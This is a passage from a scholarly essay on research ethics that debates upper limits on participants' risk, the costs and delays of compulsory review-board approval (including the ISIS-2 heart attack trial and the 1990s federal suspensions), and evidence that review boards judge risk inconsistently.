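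Other opponents of a ceiling on risk would leave the committee an even larger role. *'Risky Research' Redux* (2021), a philosopher's blog post, holds that there is no absolute upper limit if volunteers give informed consent, but that the social value of the knowledge must outweigh the risk, which someone has to judge. The philosopher Robert Steel, whom Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues quote, thinks that even a study with a very unfavourable balance of risks can treat its participants acceptably if its goals and its way of selecting participants are sensitive to their values. So a person can reject every fixed limit and still want committees to weigh risk. The purer view, that valid consent justifies any risk, has few supporters according to *Exploring the ethics of tuberculosis human challenge models*, and standard approaches to research ethics do not reflect it.

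### Mountains, dangerous jobs and donated kidneys

Much of the view's appeal comes from comparing research with other risky activities. Adults are allowed to climb dangerous mountains or fight fires for a living, so it looks inconsistent to stop them from joining a dangerous study.

Mountaineering is the weakest of these comparisons. Ross and Athanassoulis, in *The Role of Research Ethics Committees in Making Decisions About Risk*, distinguish the person who decides on a risk, the person who may be harmed and the person who may benefit. A climber is usually all three. A healthy volunteer in an early drug trial bears the harm, while future patients benefit, as do researchers and sponsors through promotions or profits. The volunteer also lets someone else expose him to the danger. The law treats that difference as important. One of the 2004 article's own examples is that suicide is lawful in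 Britain but assisting it is not. If the law is stricter when another person inflicts the harm, a committee can be stricter than the rules on climbing without being stricter than the law in general.

Dangerous jobs are a closer comparison to research, because firefighters and paramedics take risks for other people. Alex John London once proposed that the net risks of research should not exceed those that society permits in such activities. Miller and Joffe, in *Limits to research risks*, object that a society's tolerance of a risk does not show that the risk is justified. Paquette and Shah (2020) favour an upper limit and think comparisons are the most promising way to find one, but they note that the activities usually proposed bring more certain benefits than research does and earn people considerable social esteem.

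The comparison with employment also tends to leave out some of employment's rules. An employer generally has to remove avoidable hazards even if the staff don't mind them, though the law allows some very dangerous work once the employer has taken precautions. By analogy, a committee could forbid the pointless biopsy, which Edwards and her colleagues would not allow, but necessary risk would have no fixed limit. Both jobs and studies may also need a worthwhile purpose. *Risk, Double Effect, and the Social Benefit Requirement* argues that employers and researchers alike treat people as mere means if they offer them money to face danger for something of no social value.

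Miller and Joffe prefer to compare research with living organ donation to strangers, since research usually benefits people the volunteers do not know. They imagine surgeons removing kidneys from healthy volunteers for a laboratory experiment on preserving organs, and throwing the kidneys away afterwards. Even setting aside the waste of a transplantable kidney, they doubt that any particular experiment could justify this, because nobody can quantify the experiment's chance of contributing something useful.

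An anti-paternalist can reply that the volunteer should hear about this uncertainty and decide for herself. But she is badly placed to judge how much an experiment will add to transplant medicine, so even if she knows her own values perfectly, she has to rely on someone else's estimate of that benefit.

The same reasoning can support great risks when the benefit is large enough. Around 1900, the American army doctor Walter Reed exposed volunteers in Cuba to mosquitoes and infected blood to find out how yellow fever spread. Estimates of the disease's death rate ranged from 10% to 60%, and doctors could offer only supportive care. Several of the 33 volunteers fell ill, and one investigator who had experimented on himself died. Miller and Joffe think comparable risks might be acceptable today in a public health emergency, and they reject any limit fixed in advance. But they still want someone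 to judge whether the risk is proportionate, while Edwards and her colleagues would leave that judgement to volunteers.

### The exception for money

Edwards and her colleagues make one exception to their anti-paternalism. They would give committees some discretion to stop a trial that uses payment to exploit people who are vulnerable to it, such as the poor. They need no exception for threats, because someone who joins under a threat has not validly consented, but payment is a harder case.

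"Research Ethics Committees and Paternalism" argues that competent adults should decide for themselves which research risks to accept, but it makes an exception by letting committees ban large payments. If the reason for the ban is that large payments cloud judgement, it protects the validity of consent, as the rest of the paper's view requires. But illness and hope cloud judgement too, which is roughly why Garrard and Dawson find the exception unjustified. If the reason is instead that the payment exploits people who understand the offer perfectly well, the committee is blocking an offer that a competent adult would accept, and the paper has conceded much of the paternalism it opposes.

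The best defence is probably that a researcher chooses the payment and can withdraw it, which nobody can do with a patient's illness. Volunteers could still join for other reasons. However, the authors expect that the trial would probably not happen. They also ask how a committee would identify the less well off, or tell a manipulative payment from an ordinary one, and they want close monitoring of committees that use this power.

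The exception also fits badly with the comparison to dangerous jobs, since workers often expect extra pay for danger. Różyńska (2022) reports in *A few remarks on limits of research risks and research payments* that there is no consensus among ethicists and policymakers on whether payments to participants should rise with risk. Anyone who defends risky research by comparing it to firefighting will find it hard to object to higher pay for higher risk. Ross and Athanassoulis conclude more broadly that once committees police inducements and manipulation, the anti-paternalist's committee does much the same work as the paternalist's.

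### Whether both camps misdescribe the decision

Ross and Athanassoulis think that both camps misunderstand what deciding on a risk involves. They give the example of a trial of an eczema treatment that will probably bring long-term relief but slightly raises the chance of skin cancer later. Whether to join depends on how badly the eczema affects someone's life, how well she already manages it and how much she fears cancer. They also cite evidence that people without tinnitus rank it near the bottom of a list of harms, while sufferers describe it as torture.

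To judge such a risk well, a committee would have to see it from each volunteer's point of view. But its supposed advantage is impartiality, which lets it make one decision for everybody. Its members are also as fallible as volunteers. They may be hurrying through a backlog or deferring to a forceful chair, while a volunteer has only one study to think about. Ross and Athanassoulis conclude that a committee cannot claim to act in volunteers' best interests.

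They base this conclusion on virtue ethics, which judges a decision by the character it expresses, rather than on autonomy. They also draw on Aristotle's idea that people flourish through what they do. Someone who decides whether to risk her health for strangers is acting on her idea of a good life, and a committee that decides for her takes away her chance to act well. But she may also act badly. A patient who refuses to read about the eczema trial because "whatever happens, happens" has decided rashly, even if by chance she is put in the control group and comes to no harm. A signature is therefore not enough, and committees should still keep out influences that spoil good decisions, make sure that researchers have the moral skill to handle uncertainty, and perhaps oversee recruitment so that participants have enough practical wisdom to choose.

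The eczema trial suits this argument because sensible people would disagree about joining it. They would disagree much less about Segal and Wendler's imagined study with a 50% risk of death, and a committee can predict that without knowing anyone's fears. The philosopher Alex Rajczi suggests approving a study if competent, informed people with stable values would enter it. Ross and Athanassoulis rightly answer that such people would choose differently from one another, but a committee could limit its refusals to studies that hardly any of them would enter.

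Ross and Athanassoulis's own proposal could be more intrusive than a limit on risk. A recruiter who turned away a competent adult for being rash would be judging that person individually, and the committee overseeing the recruiter would need wisdom that Ross and Athanassoulis see no special reason to expect of its members. They acknowledge that their proposal would change who should sit on committees. *The Role of Research Ethics Committees*, the 2021 article on fair offers, also rejects both camps, but it gives a more modest task to an overseer who acts for society. Ross and Athanassoulis have not ruled out such a role, since they allow that a committee's authority might rest on some value other than the volunteer's best interests.

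### A right to join

Shaw claims that everyone should have a right to take part in research without others making paternalistic decisions about risk for them. Plausibly, this means that nobody should stop a volunteer from taking part if the researcher is also willing. It can hardly be a right to a place in a trial, because researchers routinely exclude people for scientific reasons.

Jansen and Wall deny that there is any basic right of this kind. In *Paternalism and fairness in clinical research* (2008), they argue that fairness justifies some paternalistic protection, because poor decision-makers would otherwise end up worse off than good ones. Edwards and Wilson reply in *Hard paternalism, fairness and clinical research* (2012) that it is far from clear who counts as a poor decision-maker, and that the freedom to enter a risky study can sometimes matter more than equality. They add that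 regulators may be able to find out what values lie behind a volunteer's choice, and would then not need to ban a study for everybody. Edwards was less hopeful about regulators in 2004, when she and her colleagues stressed how little committees know about individuals. *Reconsidering paternalism in clinical research* argues that the alleged right does not defeat the case for limits.

Patients have a stronger claim than healthy volunteers to decide for themselves what risks to take. *'Risky' research and participants' interests* argues that they may have a strong interest in joining trials with greater than usual risks, and perhaps, in some cases, a right to do so. Dying patients have less to lose and little time left to contribute. But a committee can already approve a dangerous drug trial for them, because it weighs the drug's risks against what they can expect without it. The American Right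 to Try Act of 2018 goes further for treatment outside trials. It lets some patients with life-threatening illnesses seek, without the FDA's permission, drugs that have passed only initial safety testing, though it does not oblige companies to supply them.

The claimed right would therefore matter most to a dying person who wants to accept net risk for other people's sake. Eyal thinks a study aimed at curing HIV could be ethical even if it offered participants more risk than benefit, provided its social value was likely to be tremendous. But desperately ill people often believe an experimental treatment will help them, even after signing a form that promises no benefit. This belief, which ethicists call the therapeutic misconception, makes consent least reliable among some of the people with the best claim to take part. It is not a reason to refuse a patient who knows that a biopsy won't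 help her and still wants to give one.

### Valid consent and limits on researchers

Part of the disagreement with the protective view is about whether researchers can obtain valid consent in practice. Edwards and her colleagues assume that the volunteer is competent and has understood the study, but surveys of trial participants suggest that about a third do not understand the risks. An anti-paternalist who takes those surveys seriously should want much stricter consent requirements, and should accept that a study has to stop if its researchers cannot meet them. Battisti, Capulli and Picozzi (2024), in *The First- and Second-Order Ethical Reasons Approach*, list the difficulty of obtaining informed consent among the considerations that may still guide challenge trials even if the duty not to harm raises no objection. They also list public trust and the protection of the weaker party, and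 better consent forms would not remove either concern.

The other part is whether a limit on researchers also limits volunteers. Defenders of limits can say that a committee governs only what researchers do, and that nobody is entitled to a researcher's help. But a volunteer whom one researcher turns away can look for another, whereas compulsory review binds every researcher it covers. And while a climber can set off without a guide, hardly anyone can run a drug trial alone. The rule therefore restricts the volunteer too, and its defenders need to show that a researcher would do wrong by accepting her offer. The Nuremberg Code comes close to recognizing this. It forbids experiments that give reason beforehand to expect death or disabling injury, "except, perhaps", where the experimenting physicians also serve as subjects. Miller and Joffe explain that the judges had Reed's yellow fever experiments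 in mind.

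## The case that compulsory prior review does more harm than good

Edwards and Shaw would limit a committee's reasons for refusing a study but would still require researchers to get its approval before starting. Other critics object to that requirement. Carl Schneider, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Censor's Hand* (2015) that requiring approval for each study inevitably does more harm than good. In *From Oversight to Overkill*, Simon Whitney, a doctor and lawyer who once sat on Stanford's review board, blames American boards for delays that kill patients, though he would reform the boards rather than abolish them. The historian Zachary Schrag concentrates on the social sciences, where he thinks the problem that prior review is meant to solve hardly exists.

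These critics could agree that limiting the risks adults may accept is right in principle and still object that enforcing those limits through boards causes more deaths than it prevents.

### Why boards might err towards delay

Suppose a trial has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a participant and a 1 in 10 chance of establishing a treatment that will save 100 lives a month. An ethics committee could halve the risk to participants by requiring another safety test, which would delay the trial by a month. On average, the test would prevent 0.0005 deaths among participants, while the delay would lead to ten more deaths among future patients.

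A board that cared equally about everyone would let the trial go ahead. But a participant who dies is an identifiable victim, reporters can find out who approved the study, and the university may face a lawsuit or federal sanctions. The patients who die during the extra month never learn that a treatment was on its way. The researcher may be angry about the delay, but as Schneider told Inside Higher Ed, researchers can't risk alienating the people who control their work. A board that wants to avoid trouble will therefore order the test, even if the delay leads to a thousand deaths.

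Schneider adds that boards answer to nobody and need not even explain their decisions. The second claim is too strong, since federal rules require boards to give written reasons for a refusal. But those rules give researchers no right of appeal to an outside body.

Boards also face pressure to be lenient. Their members are often the researcher's colleagues, and their university wants her grant. Even the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that campaigns for faster review, warns that university boards may go easy on influential, well-funded investigators. Which pressure is stronger probably depends on how much a university fears its regulators, and that fear rose sharply in the late 1990s.

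### How the suspensions changed American boards

Until then, a typical board had an unpaid faculty chair and one clerical assistant. In *Regulating Human Research*, Babb, a sociologist who served on Boston College's board, calls this the era of "approximate compliance" because members took ethics seriously but often paid little attention to the letter of the rules. In June 1998 the health department's inspector general warned that heavy workloads and conflicts of interest were straining boards' ability to protect people, according to a timeline in the blog post *Astralcodexten IRB history error*. Federal regulators then became much more aggressive.

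Regulators visited Duke University's medical centre in December 1998 and found meetings without a quorum, inconsistent records, inadequate re-review of continuing studies and two grants officials sitting on the ethics board. After rejecting two corrective plans, they barred the centre from enrolling participants in May 1999. About 2,000 experiments stopped, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Government halts Duke's human research* (1999), and a cardiologist had to send home a patient with chest pains on the first day of an experimental therapy. The regulators lifted the ban four days later, after Duke produced a satisfactory plan that included a second board. Within a year, they had halted some or all research at seven other centres, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Preserving Public Trust* (2001).

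The July 2001 suspension at Johns Hopkins University followed the death of Ellen Roche, the volunteer in the asthma experiment. It covered 2,400 experiments with 15,000 participants, according to PBS's *Research Halt*. In its letter to the university, the Office for Human Research Protections (2001), which enforces the Common Rule for HHS, found that the investigators and the board had missed published evidence linking hexamethonium, the drug Roche inhaled, to lung damage. A routine database search would have found it. The office also found that Johns Hopkins' boards never discussed most new protocols at a meeting, and that the medical school had no minutes for 18 of its last 21 meetings. The criticism that the crackdown punished bad paperwork is therefore more accurate for Duke than for Johns Hopkins.

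The regulators' other letters also covered more than record-keeping. Weil, Rooney, McNeilly and colleagues (2010) report in *OHRP Compliance Oversight Letters* that regulators made 1,120 criticisms of 155 institutions between October 1998 and June 2002. Consent forms and procedures accounted for 27% of them, and boards' initial review of protocols for 25%. Over the next five years, the share for consent rose to 34%, while poor records, including minutes, made up only 4%. But consent forms are documents too, and lengthening one is an easy way for a board to respond to criticism. At Johns Hopkins, the regulators objected that the forms used complex language and that the boards, preferring short forms, were leaving out important information.

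According to Babb, universities put so much effort into documentation because lawsuits over review are rare and the main threat is a federal audit. Auditors cannot set ethical precedents, and mostly check whether the right people met, considered the required criteria and followed their own procedures. A university can pass only if it has a record of every decision. The federal office had just 22 employees when Babb visited, and audits were unlikely, but the consequences of failing one could be severe. Universities therefore adopted the strictest reading of unclear rules, which Babb calls "hypercompliance", and hired full-time staff to apply it. By 2007 more than half of the review offices in one survey had at least three full-time employees. They took over many decisions from professors, including which studies were exempt.

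The threat has since faded. Carome (2017) reports in *Outrage of the Month* that federal regulators opened formal investigations into 195 of 487 allegations (40%) between 2000 and 2003, but only 22 of 456 (5%) between 2012 and 2015. Carome, who had defended the Duke suspension to reporters as a federal official, thinks participants can no longer rely on the government to enforce the rules. If boards were cautious only because they feared regulators, they should have relaxed. Babb finds that many offices did become faster and more flexible from the mid-2000s, but the professional staff stayed.

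She calls the American system "a great deal better than nothing" and does not conclude that the country should abandon review. Edward Dove, who quotes this in his Jotwell review of her book, adds from his own research that members still play the central role on Britain's health service committees. Much of the bureaucracy that critics describe may therefore come from how the United States enforces prior review, rather than from prior review itself.

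### Deaths from a delayed heart attack trial

ISIS-2, a trial of treatments for heart attacks, recruited about 17,200 patients in 16 countries between 1985 and 1987. In the trial, aspirin and streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, together reduced deaths from heart and circulatory disease over five weeks by 42%. Britain contributed about 6,000 patients, and the much larger United States only about 400. British doctors could obtain consent by mentioning that the patient would be in a study, while American patients had to sign a 1,750-word form during a heart attack.

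In 2011 Whitney and Schneider estimated how many Americans died because the form slowed the trial. They multiplied four numbers:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible patients | 19,633 a month | 31% of the 760,000 Americans admitted to hospital with heart attacks in 1987 |
| Reduction in deaths | 5.6 percentage points | The trial's result for the two drugs together |
| Delay | 8 months | The time saved if the United States had recruited as many patients a month as Britain |
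| Increase in use | 75 percentage points | From at most 1% before the trial to 76% of eligible patients in 1998 |

Hunter (2015), in *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*, reports their result as 6,538 deaths. The rounded inputs give 6,597, probably because the reduction in deaths was rounded.

The estimate uses the level of treatment ten years later, although doctors did not all adopt the drugs at once. If the delay moved the whole course of adoption back by eight months, the same number of patients missed treatment whether adoption was fast or slow.

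The weakest input to the estimate is the length of the delay. Britain recruited 177 patients a month and the United States 12, but American hospitals may have recruited slowly for reasons other than the consent rules, and Whitney and Schneider admit that they cannot prove how much of the gap the rules caused. Rory Collins, one of the trial's lead investigators, put the delay at six months, which would lower the estimate to about 4,900 deaths. If the United States had recruited as many patients per head as Britain, the trial would have ended 20 months sooner, which would raise the estimate to about 16,300.

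The eight months consist entirely of slow recruitment, which Whitney and Schneider attribute to consent rules, and include no time a committee spent reviewing the protocol. The estimate is therefore poor evidence against prior review as such. Even without boards, researchers would have to obtain consent, and Hunter argues that some of the delay, perhaps most, came from requirements they ought to meet anyway. Boards share some of the blame, because they approve long forms and often demand them. A few plain sentences would surely have served a patient with chest pains better than 1,750 words. But the calculation does not measure how much of the eight months a shorter form would have saved.

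David Christie and his colleagues made a cruder estimate, for Australia, that does concern committee review. About 36,000 Australians died of cancer each year, and survival was improving by about 1% annually, or roughly 360 fewer deaths. Review of one cancer trial had taken two months, a sixth of a year, so they calculated that such delays caused about 60 deaths a year. The estimate assumes that all progress against cancer comes from trials that wait two months for approval, but much of it comes from earlier diagnosis or research done abroad.

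ISIS-2 was also an unusually successful trial of treatments for a very common emergency. Delaying a trial of a useless drug causes no deaths, so multiplying 6,538 by the number of trials that boards review would not give the total deaths from delay. Hunter further objects that researchers work on other projects while they wait, so the total amount of research hardly falls. That is plausible for a laboratory with several studies of similar value, but less so when the delayed trial matters far more than the work done in the meantime, as ISIS-2 did.

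### Measured delays and costs

Applications in New South Wales spent an average of 77 days in review in 2012, according to Hunter. Committees had them for 45 of those days, and researchers had them for the other 32, presumably to make changes. Some of those changes may have improved the studies, so the 77 days were not necessarily all wasted.

Some of the longest delays occur before a committee sees anything. The Institute for Progress describes a rare-disease study that took two and a half years to get approval, though it used only stored samples. The university discouraged the investigators from writing their own application and sent them to an employee who wrote applications for its board. The first draft took six months, and contradictory edits followed. An independent board that later saw an anonymised version thought the study would almost certainly be exempt, and estimated that its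 review would take about seven days and cost $1,105. A single anonymous case chosen by a campaigning organisation cannot show how common such delays are, but it does show an office obstructing research that posed almost no risk and probably did not need a committee's approval.

Duplicate review is another cause of delay. In INVESTED, a trial of two flu vaccines in people with heart disease, hospitals that relied on a central board got approval in 81 days on average, compared with 121 for the rest. But those using the central board reported higher initial costs, and some repeated parts of the review anyway. The Institute for Progress wants to let federally funded researchers choose their own board.

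Boards also cost money to run. Babb cites a 2007 survey in which the median board at an academic medical centre cost $781,224 a year, with salaries the largest expense. Schneider says dealing with boards can consume 15% of a multi-site study's budget. That figure comes from reports published before federal rules generally required such studies to use a single board, so it may be too high for federally funded research today.

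### Interviews and fieldwork under medical rules

Phrases in the Common Rule such as "subjects' disorder or condition" suggest that its writers had medical experiments in mind, according to Schrag's *How Talking Became Human Subjects Research*. Yet the rule's definition of a human subject also covers people who only answer questions. According to Babb, universities reviewed social scientists' research much more closely after the federal crackdown. The rules had not changed, but universities had begun to read them more strictly and to apply them to unfunded and exempt studies.

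These rules suit a drug trial because the researcher knows in advance what she will do and to whom. An ethnographer, who studies people by spending time among them, often does not know whom she will meet or what she will ask. Schrag (2011), in *The case against ethics review in the social sciences*, describes Irena Grugulis's attempt to observe work at a computer games company. Her committee demanded written consent from about 250 employees, every delivery person, and any barista or waitress who served her while she was out with an informant. It relented after a long correspondence. Another committee stopped the anthropologist Scott Atran from interviewing failed suicide bombers, partly because it believed that prisoners could not consent freely. Schrag suggests that the interviews might have helped prevent an attack, but there is no way to check.

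Schrag also argues that the medical duty to avoid harm is sometimes the wrong standard. One sociologist watched managers at a Ford factory order employees to keep working beside a colleague's corpse, and publishing that may well harm the managers, as it should. Rules meant to protect groups can also silence people within them. In 1998 Canada began requiring researchers to get approval from band councils, the governing bodies of Indigenous communities, before interviewing members, so a council could block interviews with dissidents.

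Schrag thinks social scientists rarely hurt people; if they often did, committees might still be worth the trouble. Stuart Plattner, who handled these questions at the National Science Foundation from 1993 to 2006, never learned of anyone harmed by taking part in anthropological research. But he would have heard only about harm that somebody reported, and Schrag describes two cases himself. The sociologist Sudhir Venkatesh showed notes on residents' secret earnings to two powerful people in a Chicago housing project, who used the notes to extort money. Nancy Scheper-Hughes offended an Irish village by writing about its residents' supposed incestuous anxieties.

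Schrag mentions that such work could be reviewed before publication instead of before fieldwork. That might have spared the Irish villagers, but it would have come too late for the people Venkatesh studied in Chicago. A committee could have asked him beforehand who would see his notes, although it might just as easily have focused on his consent form.

The 2017 revision of the Common Rule addressed some of these complaints, but it helped ethnographers less, since their long and unpredictable fieldwork often fits no exemption.

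### What the critics would put in place of prior approval

Schneider would rely mainly on punishing researchers who do wrong. He points out that doctors give patients unproven treatments every day and journalists invade people's privacy, but neither group needs a board's permission each time. The comparison with journalists works well for interviews, but the one with doctors is weaker because a doctor's unproven treatment is meant to help the patient, while the rheumatologist's research biopsies are not.

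Liability can compensate Roche's family only after the death, though the prospect of a lawsuit also prevents some harm by making researchers more careful. But liability works only if participants discover that someone has wronged them. The men at Tuskegee could not sue over a deception they did not know about, and a patient whose trial drug damages her heart may blame her age. Schrag accepts that participants may lack the knowledge, means or time to complain. But prior review does not guarantee safety either, since Roche died in a study that a board had approved.

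Schrag describes several alternatives for the social sciences. Universities could train researchers in the ethical problems of their own disciplines and have experts in those disciplines review the work. Researchers who followed a standard template for low-risk studies could skip review. Legislators could also pass shield laws to stop prosecutors from seizing confidential notes, which consent forms cannot prevent.

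Whitney wants to return to something like the boards that existed before 1998, with less federal interference. He would allow spoken or very brief consent for studies without risk, leave trivial risks out of consent forms, and let researchers appeal to a dean or chancellor. But in 2001 Johns Hopkins still had boards with too few staff and too many protocols, and they approved most studies without discussing them at a meeting. Returning to the old model would require some way to prevent that.

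Resnik (2015), in *The Misregulation of Research?*, calls Schneider's thesis radical. George Annas, a health lawyer at Boston University, agrees with part of it in *Research Censorship on Campus* (2015). He would exempt all surveys and interviews of adults but keep boards for other research, citing emergency trials without consent and studies of extremely premature babies, in which patients cannot refuse to take part. Annas would give the public a majority of board seats, open meetings to everyone, and let a national body hear appeals and publish its reasons.

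Nobody can settle the dispute by counting the studies boards refuse. AAUP's *Regulated Research* quotes Schrag's admission that we "cannot measure the research lost to ethics review", because scholars who expect trouble may never apply. Dangerous studies that researchers never propose because they know a board would refuse them also leave no record. Schrag thinks defenders of compulsory review should have to prove its benefits, and even *Social science and ethics review* (2012), a reply to him, agrees that the evidence is lacking. His demand seems fair for interviews with adults, where serious harm is rare and people can usually stop talking. It is less fair for the first human trial of a drug, which can kill a volunteer before anyone can complain.

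## Whether committees judge risk accurately and consistently

Reviewing a drug's first human trial in advance protects volunteers only if the committee can tell a dangerous protocol from a safe one. The Common Rule gives American boards no method for deciding whether a risk is reasonable, but ethicists have proposed two.

### Two methods for weighing a trial's risks

Suppose a neurologist wants to compare a new drug for multiple sclerosis with the standard one in 300 adults. She also wants to measure how much of the drug reaches the nervous system, so each patient would have a lumbar puncture, in which a doctor draws spinal fluid through a needle in the lower back. The result won't affect anyone's treatment. If one patient in ten gets a headache lasting several days and one in 5,000 has a serious complication, such as an infection, the committee should expect about 30 bad headaches and a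 6% chance that someone in the trial will be seriously hurt.

Research ethicists use the term "fallacy of the package deal" for the mistake of justifying one procedure's risks by another's benefits. A careless committee might decide that the trial is good for patients because the drug could slow the disease, which matters far more than a headache. But the patients could take the drug without having the puncture, so the drug's benefits cannot justify the puncture. Both methods avoid this mistake by judging each procedure separately.

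Charles Weijer, a physician and philosopher, developed component analysis with the legal scholar Paul Miller. A committee using it takes these steps:

1. It labels a procedure therapeutic if there is evidence that it might benefit the patient, and nontherapeutic if researchers do it only to answer their scientific question.
2. It approves a therapeutic procedure only in clinical equipoise, meaning that expert clinicians honestly disagree about whether it or the accepted treatment is better.
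3. It makes sure that the nontherapeutic procedures carry no more risk than the science requires, and then decides whether the knowledge is worth the risk that remains.
4. If participants cannot consent, it allows at most a minor increase over minimal risk from the nontherapeutic procedures.

The new drug passes if neurologists disagree about whether it is better than the old one. The committee would ask whether a blood test could answer the question instead of the puncture, or whether 50 patients would be enough. Using only 50 would reduce the expected number of headaches from 30 to 5.

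David Wendler and Franklin Miller proposed the net risks test in 2007, and Wendler later developed it into a fuller framework with Annette Rid. The committee compares each procedure's risks and possible benefits for the participant with those of the available alternatives, including doing nothing. If an alternative would be better for the participant, the difference is a net risk. The committee reduces the net risks where it can, adds up the rest, and decides whether the total is tolerable and the study valuable enough to justify it. The alternative to the puncture is not having one, so all of its risk is net risk. The drug carries no net risk if its prospects are at least as good as the standard drug's.

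The two methods give the same answer here, but they would differ if neurologists agreed that the new drug was slightly worse and the neurologist wanted to test it because it cost a tenth as much. Component analysis would rule out the trial because there would be no equipoise. Under the net risks test, the patients' small loss would be a net risk that the value of a cheap drug might justify. The methods could also give different answers if the puncture helped doctors detect a rare brain infection caused by the drug. A committee using component analysis would have to choose one label for the puncture even though it had two purposes, while a committee using the net risks test would count the puncture's benefit against its risk.

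Wendler and Franklin Miller think such labels confuse committees. Weijer and Paul Miller replied that the net risks test neither protects participants nor gives committees a standard they can apply consistently, but their own method doesn't fully provide such a standard either. Under both methods, a committee still has to judge whether learning something about spinal fluid justifies 30 headaches, so two committees could follow the same method perfectly and disagree.

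If the patients were 11 years old, federal law would limit the net risk, and the decision would depend on whether a lumbar puncture is more than "a minor increase over minimal risk".

### How 188 chairs classified the same procedures

For *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards* (2004), Shah, Whittle and colleagues surveyed the chairs of 188 American boards by telephone in 2002, 84% of those eligible. They asked the chairs to classify, by risk, procedures that researchers might perform on healthy 11-year-olds purely for research. The table gives some of their answers. The last column, calculated from the survey's counts, is the chance that two chairs picked at random chose the same class.

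| Procedure | Minimal risk | Minor increase | More than a minor increase | Two chairs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One blood draw | 81% | 17% | 1% | 68% |
| Magnetic resonance scan, no sedation | 48% | 35% | 9% | 36% |
| Confidential survey of sexual activity | 44% | 29% | 19% | 31% |
| Allergy skin test | 23% | 43% | 27% | 31% |
| One dose of an antibiotic with a 1 in 100,000 risk of death | 7% | 30% | 59% | 44% |
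| Lumbar puncture with sedation | 3% | 12% | 82% | 69% |
| Lumbar puncture without sedation, in ill children who have had many | 6% | 32% | 56% | 41% |

The committee chairs largely agreed that a lumbar puncture is too risky for a healthy child who would not benefit from it. They disagreed much more about ill children who were used to the procedure. For these children, 56% judged the risk to be above the legal limit and 38% judged it to be below. One hospital's board might well approve a study that another's would refuse.

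The antibiotic question is the most revealing because the chairs did not have to estimate the risk. The interviewers told them that the drug killed one child in 100,000 and had no other adverse effects. Even so, 59% classified the study as too risky to approve and 37% did not. If only one classification is correct under the regulation, at least 37% of the chairs were wrong.

Shah and colleagues suspect that the majority was wrong. The legal benchmark for minimal risk is the risk of daily life, which includes riding in a car, and they put a child's risk of dying on a single car trip across town in rush hour at about 1 in 100,000. That figure looks much too high. The estimate quoted earlier for a single ride was at most 1 in 300,000, and in 2002 about 1.5 people died for every 100 million miles driven on American roads, which makes the risk of a ten-mile trip roughly 1 in 7 million. The majority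 may therefore have been right. If specialists writing about the benchmark can misjudge it this badly, chairs answering by telephone could be expected to disagree.

Some other answers were mistaken. Ten per cent of chairs counted payment as a direct benefit to the child, although federal guidance says it is not. Sixty per cent would count psychological counselling that the research did not require, which is the fallacy of the package deal. These mistakes matter because finding a direct benefit lets a board approve risks above the limit that otherwise applies to children.

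A board might judge risk better than a chair on the telephone, who has no protocol to read and no colleagues to object. During a meeting, members with extreme views could move towards the rest, but they could also defer to the chair.

### The same study at many boards

Researchers who run one study at several hospitals have often had to submit the same protocol to each hospital's board. Comparing the boards' decisions tests their consistency better than a telephone survey does. Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006) did this with an observational study at 43 primary care clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. One board exempted the study from review, although the study did not qualify for exemption. Ten gave it expedited review, 31 sent it to a full meeting, and one rejected it as too risky.

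Most of the changes boards wanted were to the wording of the consent form. About three-quarters of the sites had to resubmit at least once, and one had to resubmit six times, but only 12% required a change to the study's procedures or substance. Twelve boards asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them. The research staff spent about 4,680 hours on approvals over 19 months.

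Review boards have judged the same study differently. According to *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations*, McWilliams and colleagues submitted a genetic study of cystic fibrosis to 31 American boards. Twenty-four gave it full review, while seven considered it minimal risk and expedited it. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval in the Implementation of an Improvement* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) describes a study of ways to improve care that 12 boards expedited and two discussed at a full meeting. *Variation in local institutional review board evaluations of a multicenter patient safety* describes a plan to observe heart operations at five hospitals. One board exempted the study, while another held a full review and required verbal consent from patients and staff. Approval took between six weeks and six months.

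These differences overstate how often boards made mistakes, because a board may send a study that qualifies for expedited review to a full meeting. Most of the veterans' boards may therefore have acted within the rules. But the same study can't have been both harmless enough to need no review and too dangerous to allow. The two boards that insisted on riskier procedures were also wrong, however one weighs risk against knowledge.

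All of these studies were fairly safe, so they don't show how much boards would disagree about a dangerous drug. Researchers have less evidence about that, partly because the maker of a new drug is unlikely to publish an account of which boards objected.

Boards do better when they have exact rules to follow. *Assessing the Quality and Performance of Institutional Review Boards* (Hall, Feske and colleagues, 2020) compared the level of review that 313 approved protocols had received with the level indicated by the government's decision charts. The two levels matched for 97.8% of the 140 protocols that had gone to a full board. Boards answer the charts' questions to find the level of review, but no chart can determine whether the knowledge a study may produce justifies a lumbar puncture.

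Two literature reviews from 2011 found that American boards were inconsistent. Lura Abbott and Christine Grady examined 43 studies and found that boards interpreted the same regulations differently, took different lengths of time and reached different decisions. In *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, Silberman and Kahn reviewed 52 studies and found that boards given identical protocols had sometimes demanded conflicting revisions, and that some boards' decisions went against federal guidance. Both pairs searched the same medical database, so they must have counted many of the same studies. Silberman and Kahn thought the evidence was good enough to show that review burdens researchers, but too limited to estimate by how much.

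Most federally supported multi-site studies now use a single board, which makes these disagreements harder to see but doesn't necessarily make the reviews more accurate. When 43 clinics share a board, one mistaken approval of a dangerous procedure exposes patients at all of them instead of at one. Local boards can still object, but Thomas Harter, who chairs a hospital board in the American Midwest, isn't sure that they all read such protocols closely. He told Kusterbeck (2025), in *IRBs Inconsistently Assess Scientific Merit*, that his own board has occasionally questioned whether a nationally approved study could answer its research question.

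### What members discuss, and what they leave out

Boards can reach different decisions because their members weigh the same risks differently, or because some boards never discuss them. For *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule* (2012), Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues recorded 20 board meetings at ten leading American medical centres between 2006 and 2009. They also read the application for each of the 104 protocols discussed. If an application did not adequately address a Common Rule criterion, they checked whether anyone at the meeting raised it.

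| Criterion | Reviews where it needed discussion | Reviews where nobody raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimising risk | 82 | 17 (21%) |
| Weighing risk against benefit | 91 | 52 (57%) |
| Fair selection of participants | 52 | 31 (60%) |
| Monitoring data for safety | 59 | 32 (54%) |
| Privacy and confidentiality | 52 | 13 (25%) |
| Protecting vulnerable participants | 55 | 7 (13%) |
| Informed consent | 104 | 2 (2%) |

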